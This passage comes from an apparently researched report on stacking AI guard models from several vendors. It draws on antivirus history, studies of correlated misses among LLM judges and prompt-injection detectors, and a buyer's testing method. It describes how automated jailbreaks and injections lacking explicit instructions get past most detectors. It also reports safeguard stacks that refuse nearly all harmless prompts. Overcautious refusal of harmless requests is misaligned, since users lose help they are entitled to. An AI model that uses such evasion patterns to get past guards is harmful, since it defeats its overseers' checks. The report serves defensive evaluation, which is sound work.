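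Results were similar for a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek. On the 431 dangerous actions it examined, its phi was between 0.40 and 0.50 with the other judges and 0.06 with the fixed patterns.

Yang converts these results into the number of independent detectors that would produce the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the detectors' own miss rates. Claude Haiku misses 13.6% of the actions and Claude Opus 10.9%, so g is 12.2%. Together they miss 6.25%, which gives n = 1.32. By this measure, two judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent detectors, and a judge with the fixed patterns is worth 1.9 to 2.1.

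The fixed patterns would probably do worse on unfamiliar actions, because their developers had tuned them on 300 of the 1,119 actions and patched them after seeing another 630. The patterns missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in the remaining set, which covered topics they did not target. Yang also ran the patterns and the Claude models on 558 pieces of risky code collected by another team. Every detector missed most of them. The number missed by both the patterns and the Claude models was about halfway between what independent misses would produce and what complete overlap would produce.

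A more accurate detector does not necessarily improve a stack. Adding patterns for cloud services reduced the fixed patterns' misses from 78 to 62, but at least one judge in every group of three had already caught each of the newly caught actions.

Some of the correlation between judges arises because certain actions are hard for all of them, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yang could not determine how much. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which detectors were used to measure difficulty and how reviews were counted.

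A judge's measured performance also depended on how referrals to human review were counted. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the reviewer stops all 47, but 9.8% if none are stopped. Qwen3Guard's customers similarly have to decide whether "controversial" counts as a flag.

Hosted models can also change without notice. In 50 of 112 batches, the service answered requests for Claude Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8. In 36 of these, the switch showed only in the model name in the call records. When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, the judges' miss rates changed considerably, but the judges still shared many misses with each other and few with the fixed patterns.

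None of these judges is a dedicated guard model, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test commercial stacks, so neither study provides a joint miss rate for two vendors' commercial guards.

### Gains from adding detectors

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, tested detectors for prompt injections that attackers plant in web pages to hijack AI agents. They ran five text detectors on 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless passages, then combined their verdicts. The published rates correspond to these counts:

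| Detector or rule | Malicious passages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor (uses GPT-4o) | 274 | 3 |
| DataSentinel | 180 | 29 |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 92 | 11 |
| Each of the other two | 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Any-flag rule | 305 | 46 |
| Majority vote | 58 | 0 |

Adding four detectors to PromptArmor caught 31 more malicious passages and raised 43 more false alarms. If the detectors' misses had been independent, the any-flag rule would have caught about 46% of the malicious passages, but it caught only 31%. The false alarms never overlapped, so a buyer who uses the any-flag rule would get every detector's false alarms added together.

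False alarms also accumulate across a page. The any-flag rule wrongly flagged 2.5% of individual user comments and issue reports, and a page contained 6.7 of these on average. Liu and colleagues estimate that, if false alarms occur independently, about 15.5% of harmless pages would contain at least one.

The majority vote did badly because two of the five detectors caught nothing, so the other three all had to flag a malicious passage for the vote to catch it.

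Most of the joint misses occurred because the detectors relied heavily on spotting explicit instructions, such as a command to ignore earlier text. All five missed 373 of the 390 passages that manipulated the agent without such an instruction, and 213 of the 216 pop-up messages in which other text obscured the instruction. These two groups account for 85% of the joint misses. Like antivirus engines that treat packaging as a sign of malware, the separately built detectors had learned to depend on the same clue.

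Changing the kind of input helped much more with the pop-ups. PromptArmor, which gives the text to GPT-4o, caught 2 of the 216. GPT-4o caught 163 when given screenshots instead. Both detectors used the same model, but the screenshots contained visual evidence that the text lacked.

Of the 2,022 malicious images, GPT-4o alone caught 38%, and the any-flag rule with five image detectors caught 50%. However, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 13.8% of harmless images. A majority vote again eliminated false alarms but caught only 1.2% of the attacks.

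When an attack does not target the second classifier, as in one of Leong's tests, the detection rate depends heavily on which classifier is used. Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 inputs, while Text-Moderation flagged 46. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini flagged 41 of 49 attacked prompts and raised false alarms on 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. Text-Moderation was the best of several candidates on these same inputs, so a buyer who had to choose in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

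Models from different vendors can also fail together because of the customer's settings. Reasoning models work through hidden intermediate steps before they answer, so a limit on output length can cut them off before they reach a verdict. With a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score in 100 attempts. If the software treats an empty answer as "safe", all three models will miss every harmful input.

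A quick test with harmless prompts may not reveal this problem. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens to return a valid score half the time on simple harmless prompts, and 117 tokens on harmful prompts with attackers' additions. Leong could not determine whether the harmful content, the greater length or the attackers' additions caused the difference.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an open chat model, Vicuna-7B, with 100 harmful requests. Only one safeguard was a guard model, so the study compares different mechanisms rather than guards from different vendors. Of the other six, two were filters that looked for unusual text in the prompt, and two were probes that read the chat model's internal activity. Another added an instruction that encouraged refusals, and the last ran several altered copies of the prompt and took a vote on the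 answers.

The researchers ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately and repeated it three times. Without any safeguard, the attack obtained a harmful answer in 74% of attempts. The guard model reduced this to 3% and the vote on altered copies to 65%, while the other five made no clear difference.

Before comparing pairs of safeguards, they measured how much correlation the attack produces by itself. They ran the attack three times against the unprotected model and compared which of the 100 requests succeeded each time. The average phi between runs was 0.62. With no safeguard present, this correlation came from the requests and the attack. Some requests succeeded in nearly every run and others in almost none.

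The researchers could not distinguish any of the 15 pairs without the guard model from this baseline. Phi for these pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which would normally suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses. But only five pairs exceeded the baseline, by at most 0.026, and the baseline itself varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs. The six pairs with the guard model had a phi of 0.11 or less, largely because that model blocked almost everything.

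Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average phi among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association. On a second chat model, Llama-2, it accounted for only 34%. The attack rarely succeeded there, so the baseline was too uncertain for comparing pairs.

Yang notes that correlations between judges resemble those in the earlier version of this study, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. The baseline of 0.62 is a reason to be cautious about that comparison, because safeguards can show such correlations without sharing any weakness of their own.

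These correlations come from separate attacks, so they do not give a joint miss rate. To measure misses on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786. Four others left the chat model's answer unchanged for at least 770 prompts, and two of these blocked nothing. Phi was exactly 1 between those two, and between each of them and the unprotected model. A high phi can therefore mean that neither safeguard is doing anything, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison.

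When they attacked complete stacks, the gains were smaller than the separate results had suggested.

| Safeguards | Harmful answers expected from separate results | Harmful answers observed | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |

Combining the six weaker safeguards produced less than half of the expected improvement. The researchers also tested two other pairs, and none of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. With the guard model included, the failure rates were too low to show whether the other six safeguards added anything.

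A different kind of attack changed the ranking. It used about a thirtieth as many prompts and got harmful answers from the unprotected model in 22% of attempts. With the guard model, the rate was 19%, more than six times as high as under the first attack. The added instruction, which had made no clear difference against the first attack, reduced the rate to 7%. A company that kept only the guard model after the first test would have discarded the safeguard that worked best in the second.

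### False refusals in the complete stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the separate results also understated how many harmless requests the complete stack would refuse. This was true for 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones and for 400 from OR-Bench, a collection designed to test for excessive refusals.

| | 100 similar prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
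| With the guard model only | 26% | 35% |
| With the added instruction only | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, estimated from separate results | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

The 60% estimate counts every prompt that at least one safeguard, used alone, caused the chat model to refuse. It is below the 81% expected if the safeguards acted independently, because they often caused refusals of the same prompts. But with the complete stack, the model refused another 23 prompts that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse, which more than cancelled out the benefit of this overlap.

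The extra refusals probably arose because the two safeguards that change the chat model's input can together cause a refusal that neither causes alone. Two guard models that only classify the original prompt would not interact in this way. If their verdicts stay the same when they run together, a buyer can calculate the any-flag rule's exact false alarm rate from their separate verdicts on each prompt.

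## What carries over to buying guard models from several vendors

Published tests rarely report how often two commercial guards miss the same harmful content. A buyer can use the antivirus record instead only to the extent that guards resemble antivirus engines in the input they receive, the sources they learn from and the connections between their vendors.

### Repeated files and new prompts

Antivirus engines scan the same files repeatedly, so their verdicts can be reused. In CloudAV's campus trial, one lab's users started about 20,500 programs a day from only about 217 distinct files. A gateway can rarely reuse a guard model's verdict, because few requests match exactly. Users write most prompts afresh, and applications often send the whole conversation with each new message.

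This difference affects how much work false alarms create. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of distinct harmless items. On a typical day in the campus lab, an administrator would have about four files to review, and each correction would apply whenever someone started that file again. If a company receives 20,500 different harmless prompts, the same rate produces 410 false alarms, and correcting one may not fix any of the others.

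Malware authors keep changing their files and attackers keep rewording their prompts, so antivirus engines and guard models both have to recognise new variations on old attacks. But an attacker can produce many more versions of a prompt than of a malicious program, because a changed program still has to run, while a reworded prompt only has to make sense to a language model. The attacker can then look for a version that gets past two guards. A joint miss rate measured on a fixed set of prompts is therefore probably a worse guide to how often determined attackers will get through than the same figure for files.

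### Malice and policy

A researcher can test a suspicious program by running it on an isolated computer to see whether it encrypts files or steals passwords. Adware and prank programs are borderline cases, but much malware has observable effects. A question about the dose of a prescription drug has no such effect, and whether a guard model should flag it depends on the company's policy.

Vendors' default policies differ. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, Meta's guard uses 14 hazard categories from the industry group MLCommons. *Implementing LLM Guardrails*, from Databricks, lists six for the company's safety filter. Snowflake used Llama Guard 2 in its Cortex Guard product and listed specialized advice, privacy and intellectual property among the categories covered. None of those three categories is on Databricks' list, which has separate categories for guns and controlled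 substances.

These differences can make two guards look more independent than they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts concern a subject that guard A's policy leaves out. A misses all 100, and guard B catches them all. On the other 900 prompts, both guards miss the same 45. Overall, B catches 69% of the prompts A misses, and phi is 0.53. But on the subjects that both policies cover, phi is 1 and B adds nothing. The buyer still needs protection on the missing subject, but adding a category to A might be cheaper than buying B.

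A buyer should therefore label test prompts under its own policy and compare the guards separately for each category. Prompt injection is easier to label objectively because, as with malware, a tester can observe what it does in an isolated environment, in this case by running the AI agent and seeing whether it follows the attacker's instruction.

### Updates and shared samples

Antivirus vendors update their engines constantly, and most of the label flips in Zhu and colleagues' daily scans followed an update. Guards change at very different rates. A company that downloads an open guard keeps the same model until it installs another. Hosted guards can also stay the same for a long time. Cloudflare, which runs a gateway for AI applications, built its Guardrails feature on Llama Guard 3 8B, according to its *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*. The feature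 still used Llama Guard 3 when Cloudflare last updated its *Usage considerations* in August 2026.

Other vendors change their products often. F5 (2025), a network security company, adds more than 10,000 attack patterns a month to the library behind its testing product, and customers can turn the test results into new guard rules. A test of a guard that changes this often may soon be out of date. Test results for a guard that never changes stay valid for the same prompts, but attackers have more time to find the guard's weaknesses.

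Guard vendors seem to share far fewer samples than antivirus companies do through VirusTotal. F5 describes its library as its own, and Virtue AI, another guard vendor, has more than 100 proprietary attack algorithms, according to SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Acquires AI Security Company Virtue AI*. Privacy is another obstacle, because major AI platforms let customers prohibit data retention or restrict human review of their prompts (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026, *CorrectGuard*). Under such terms, a vendor may be unable to check its own guard's verdicts, let alone share missed prompts with a competitor.

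Antivirus vendors can share verdicts on a file by exchanging its hash instead of the file. Faulkner and colleagues tested a rough equivalent for text, but used it to check verdicts rather than share them. Their software removed personal details from a prompt, converted the rest into a 3,072-bit fingerprint and added random noise. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the fingerprint whether a guard's verdict was correct. The fingerprints did little to identify a guard's errors. For three guards, using the classifier changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +3.1 percentage points compared with always accepting the guard's verdict.

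If guard vendors don't see each other's verdicts, they can't copy each other's mistakes. But a vendor that discovers a new attack also doesn't automatically warn the rest, so their customers don't benefit from the discovery. A second guard could therefore keep its advantage longer than a second antivirus engine, whose rivals soon receive the same samples. Guards can still make the same errors if they were built with the same public training data, the same underlying model, or examples generated by the same language models.

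### What a false alarm costs

One antivirus false alarm can disable a program for every customer who has it, as happened when Kaspersky's products flagged the Steam game client. A guard's false alarm usually affects one request. The user may reword it, give up or take the question elsewhere. If the guard blocks an agent in the middle of a long task, the company may lose the whole task. Most false alarms from guards probably do less harm than those from antivirus engines, but a company may have many more of them.

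It is hard to know in advance how often a guard will raise false alarms. Techzine reports Lakera's claim that its guard has a false alarm rate below 0.5%. Faulkner and colleagues measured much higher rates for three open guards on 13 public datasets.

| Guard | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 49% | 6% |

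On 100,000 harmless requests, a rate of 0.5% means 500 false alarms, and 6% means 6,000. The figures for Lakera and the open guards come from different data, so they can't be compared fairly. Four of the 13 datasets consist of instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, which not every guard is designed to catch, and the averages give small datasets as much weight as large ones. Faulkner and colleagues warn that benchmark results may be a poor guide to performance on live traffic. A buyer needs to measure false alarms on its own harmless requests.

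### One guard model under several names

Antivirus companies often sell another vendor's engine under their own name. Doing so is even easier with guard models because anyone can download several of them. Cloudflare and Snowflake built products on Llama Guard, and Databricks let customers run it on its platform.

A company that runs Llama Guard 3 8B itself and then switches on Cloudflare's Guardrails would be running the same model twice. If both use the same categories and settings, the second should catch almost nothing that the first misses. Two generations of Llama Guard, one sold by Cloudflare and the other by Snowflake, might differ more, but having different vendors does not make them independent.

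Cloudflare and Snowflake disclose which model they use, so these connections are easier to find than many in the antivirus industry. A vendor that retrains an open model and offers it only as a hosted service may not disclose which model it started from. Before paying for a second guard, a buyer should ask which model it is based on, where its training examples and labels came from, and whether it sends text to another company's detector. Cloudflare warns that it may change the model behind Guardrails, so two unrelated guards could later become related without either changing its brand.

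### Mergers among guard vendors

Large security and networking companies bought at least five guard vendors in the thirteen months from September 2024. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence first (*Fortifying the Future of Security for AI*, 2024). Palo Alto Networks then completed its purchase of Protect AI (*Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle*, 2025). SentinelOne (2025) reported in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it was buying Prompt Security. F5 announced its purchase of CalypsoAI, and Check Point (2025) confirmed its purchase of Lakera with its quarterly results.

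| Guard vendor | Buyer | Completed or announced as complete | Plans or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 24 September 2024 | Technology to go into Cisco's security and networking products |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | 22 July 2025 | To become a "cornerstone" of the Prisma AIRS platform |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | 5 September 2025 | About $180 million in cash and shares |
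| CalypsoAI | F5 | 29 September 2025 | F5 AI Guardrails introduced the same day |
| Lakera | Check Point | 22 October 2025 | To help provide a complete set of AI security products |

CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* describes a wider wave of purchases, in which Cato Networks bought Aim and Tenable bought Apex. In August 2026, Fortinet bought Virtue AI, and the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Palo Alto Networks also bought Koi, Portkey and Console that year, according to Coker's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026).

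Five different companies bought the five vendors in the table, so none of these deals put two of them under one owner. A customer with guards from Lakera and Prompt Security still had two suppliers after both sales. The risk that a customer's guards duplicate each other is greater when the buyer already sells its own guard. Palo Alto Networks already had Prisma AIRS when it bought Protect AI. Three months later, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that version 2.0 "completes the native integration" of Protect AI. A customer that uses both products should ask whether they still run separate detectors.

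F5 presented AI Guardrails as a new product on the day it completed its purchase of CalypsoAI, so the product presumably uses CalypsoAI's technology. If so, a CalypsoAI customer who adds F5's guard would be buying the same technology again.

A change of owner does not prove that two detectors share technology. The new owner may leave both products alone for years, replace one with the other, or run both models under a single name. Avast and AVG gave nearly identical verdicts in daily scans that began two years after their merger, but those scans can't show how similar the engines were before it. Unrelated companies can also use the same model, as Cloudflare and Snowflake do with Llama Guard.

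Product names are also an unreliable guide to ownership. LiteLLM's guard directory lists Lakera, EnkryptAI and Aim under their old names, although all three have new owners. After a merger, a buyer should ask about the technology and test the pair of guards again.

### How strong the precedent is

The best reason to use the antivirus record is that the same problems have already appeared in AI safeguards. A second detector usually catches some of what the first misses, but less than it would if their errors were independent. Related products are sold under different names. Detectors from unrelated vendors also learn the same shortcuts, such as flagging malware by its packaging and prompt injections by their explicit instructions.

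These similarities probably have common causes. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of shared failures requires only that some items are harder to classify than others, which is as plausible for prompts as for files. Vendors in both industries also save money by reusing models and data.

The numbers carry over much less well. CloudAV's samples date from 2006 and 2007 and the first City University samples from 2008, when engines depended heavily on signatures. Such an engine often misses a file simply because its vendor has not seen it yet. A second engine is especially useful then, because its vendor has a different collection and may already have a signature. Guards generalise from training examples, and two guards can both fail on a kind of request that is difficult for language models, even if their vendors trained them on different examples.

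The measurements are consistent with this difference. On CloudAV's newest samples, the average pair of engines had a phi of roughly 0.25, assuming that all the engines had the same miss rate. The AI judges in Yang's test had values between 0.33 and 0.60. The two tests used very different items, so the gap may have other causes. Still, a buyer should not assume that adding a second guard will cut misses by 90%, as adding a second antivirus engine did on average in the 2008 data.

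The antivirus record is more reliable as a guide to what can go wrong. It gives a buyer good reasons to check whether models from different vendors share a hidden origin, to include harmless items that resemble attacks in tests, and to count directly the attacks that the models all miss.

### A buyer's test on 1,000 harmful prompts

Suppose a company already uses guard A and wants to add either B or C. It runs all three on the same 1,000 harmful prompts.

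| Guard | Missed alone | Also missed by A | A's misses that it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | – | – |
| B | 80 | 60 | 40 of 100 |
| C | 150 | 20 | 80 of 100 |

Under the any-flag rule, C is a better addition to A than B is, even though B scores better on its own. A with C misses 20 prompts, or 2%, while A with B misses 60, or 6%. C alone misses almost twice as many prompts as B, but it catches twice as many of the prompts that A misses.

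If the guards' misses were independent, A with B would miss 0.8% and A with C 1.5%. The values of phi are:

phi for A and B = (0.06 − 0.10 × 0.08) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 0.64

phi for A and C = (0.02 − 0.10 × 0.15) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.05

A different set of prompts would give somewhat different results. If the 1,000 prompts are a random sample of the harmful requests the company expects, the approximate 95% intervals are:

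| Pair | Joint miss rate | 95% interval | Phi | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6% | 4.7% to 7.6% | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.72 |
| A and C | 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% | 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 |

The misses of A and C could therefore be independent, but those of A and B clearly aren't. Chance also can't easily explain why C is a better partner for A than B is. Both pairs were tested on the same prompts, so the buyer can compare them directly, and the difference of 4 percentage points has a 95% interval no wider than 2.3 to 5.7 points.

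These intervals are too narrow if many prompts are variations on one another. Suppose the company made 20 versions of each of 50 basic attacks, and each guard gave the same verdict on all 20 versions of an attack. The 20 joint misses of A and C would then come from a single attack. With effectively 50 prompts instead of 1,000, the interval for their joint miss rate would run from about 0.4% to 10.5%. The buyer would learn more from 1,000 different attacks, or even from a few hundred.

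Selection can also make the winner look better than it is. If a buyer tests ten candidates and picks the one with the fewest joint misses, part of its lead is probably luck. A second set of prompts, used only for the chosen pair, gives a fairer estimate.

### Choosing the rule by the cost of each error

The company also needs a set of harmless prompts. Suppose A and B each wrongly flag 2% of them and C flags 5%. The next table gives each rule's possible range of false alarm rates, and its rate if false alarms are independent. Some miss rates are also ranges because the company has not yet counted how many prompts B and C both miss.

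| Rule | Misses | False alarms, possible range | False alarms if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Block if A or B flags | 6% | 2% to 4% | 4.0% |
| Block if A or C flags | 2% | 5% to 7% | 6.9% |
| Block if any of the three flags | 0% to 2% | 5% to 9% | 8.8% |
| Block if A and B both flag | 12% | 0% to 2% | 0.04% |
| Block if A and C both flag | 23% | 0% to 2% | 0.1% |
| Block if at least two of three flag | 6% to 10% | 0% to 4% | 0.24% |

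Whether B or C is the better guard to add to A depends on how many flags it takes to block a request, so a buyer has to choose that rule first. If one flag is enough, C is better at reducing misses. If both guards have to flag the request, B is better because A and B usually catch the same prompts.

The company can compare costs with a simple condition. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful. Adding a guard under the any-flag rule is worthwhile, apart from its price and delay, if

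h × (extra share of harmful requests caught) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − h) × (extra share of harmless requests blocked) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and the models' false alarms are independent of one another. Adding B catches four more harmful requests and blocks about 1,960 more harmless ones, or about 490 per extra catch. Adding C catches eight more and blocks about 4,900 more, or about 610 per extra catch. Choosing C over B therefore catches four more harmful requests and blocks about 730 more harmless ones for each of those four.

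A company that mainly worries about rude answers might reject both guards because of the false alarms, while a company whose agent can transfer money might choose C. If 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.1%, there would be about a tenth as many false alarms per catch. Either company should also test whether making A more sensitive would achieve the same result without a second guard.

The company could block whatever A flags but send requests that only C flags to a slower, more careful check. In this example, that check would receive about 4,900 harmless requests per 100,000, which may be feasible for another model to review but expensive to have people review.

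### Running the test

The test prompts should be new to the guards. Vendors may have trained on public datasets, so better sources are recent incidents, prompts written by the company's own security testers and, where its privacy terms allow, real requests. Two people can label each prompt under the company's policy without seeing any guard's verdict, then settle their disagreements. If the company uses one guard's verdicts as labels, guards that make the same errors will score higher than they should.

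The harmless prompts should include both ordinary traffic and requests that look like attacks, such as a security team's question about a known jailbreak. Buyers need the ordinary traffic to estimate the false alarm rate, because the rate on lookalikes does not apply to normal traffic. The lookalikes can reveal a shortcut that the guard models share, much as packaged harmless files did with antivirus engines.

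Some companies may not let anyone read their users' prompts. Faulkner and colleagues tested a partial substitute for human review. They gave GPT-5.4 a text, a guard's verdict on it and ten labelled examples from other datasets, and asked whether the verdict was correct. Granite Guardian's verdicts were correct 58% of the time on average, while GPT-5.4's judgements of them were correct 84% of the time. GPT-5.4 found about 72% of the wrong verdicts, and about 75% of the verdicts it called wrong were in fact wrong.

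When a model marks a guard's verdict as wrong, it is in effect giving the opposite verdict, so this method amounts to adding a second guard, which can share errors with the first. The method was also inconsistent, since the same version improved on Qwen3Guard's verdicts in only six of the 13 datasets. A company could use it to find prompts for closer automated checks, but not to replace a test with human labels.

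Testing a hosted guard reveals the prompts to its vendor, who may then train on them. The buyer can ask the vendor not to retain the prompts, and can hold some back for a later test. The buyer should also test the guards with the settings used in live service, including limits on time and output length. If Cloudflare's guard does not respond, Cloudflare blocks the request when the customer has set at least one category to block. Some other guards can let such requests through. When a service is slow, these settings can change both the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

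Before setting a threshold, the buyer should count related guards as one vote. Suppose a company runs five guards, three of which use the same version of Llama Guard. Counting those three as one leaves three votes, so a rule that requires two flags can be met only if a different model agrees. The buyer may also want to combine the votes of guards with no known connection if they miss nearly all the same prompts.

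The company should repeat the test whenever a vendor updates a model, changes the default policy or merges two products. Logging the model version with each verdict helps, although a hosted service may not report every change. Each new test needs both the old prompts and a fresh set. Rerunning the old prompts shows exactly which verdicts have changed, but a vendor may have trained on them. The fresh set shows how the guards handle new attacks, though small changes will be hard to detect. If A and C missed 20 of 1,000 prompts in the first test and 28 of a fresh 1,000 in the next, the increase could easily be chance, but an increase to 40 would be a good reason to reconsider the pair.
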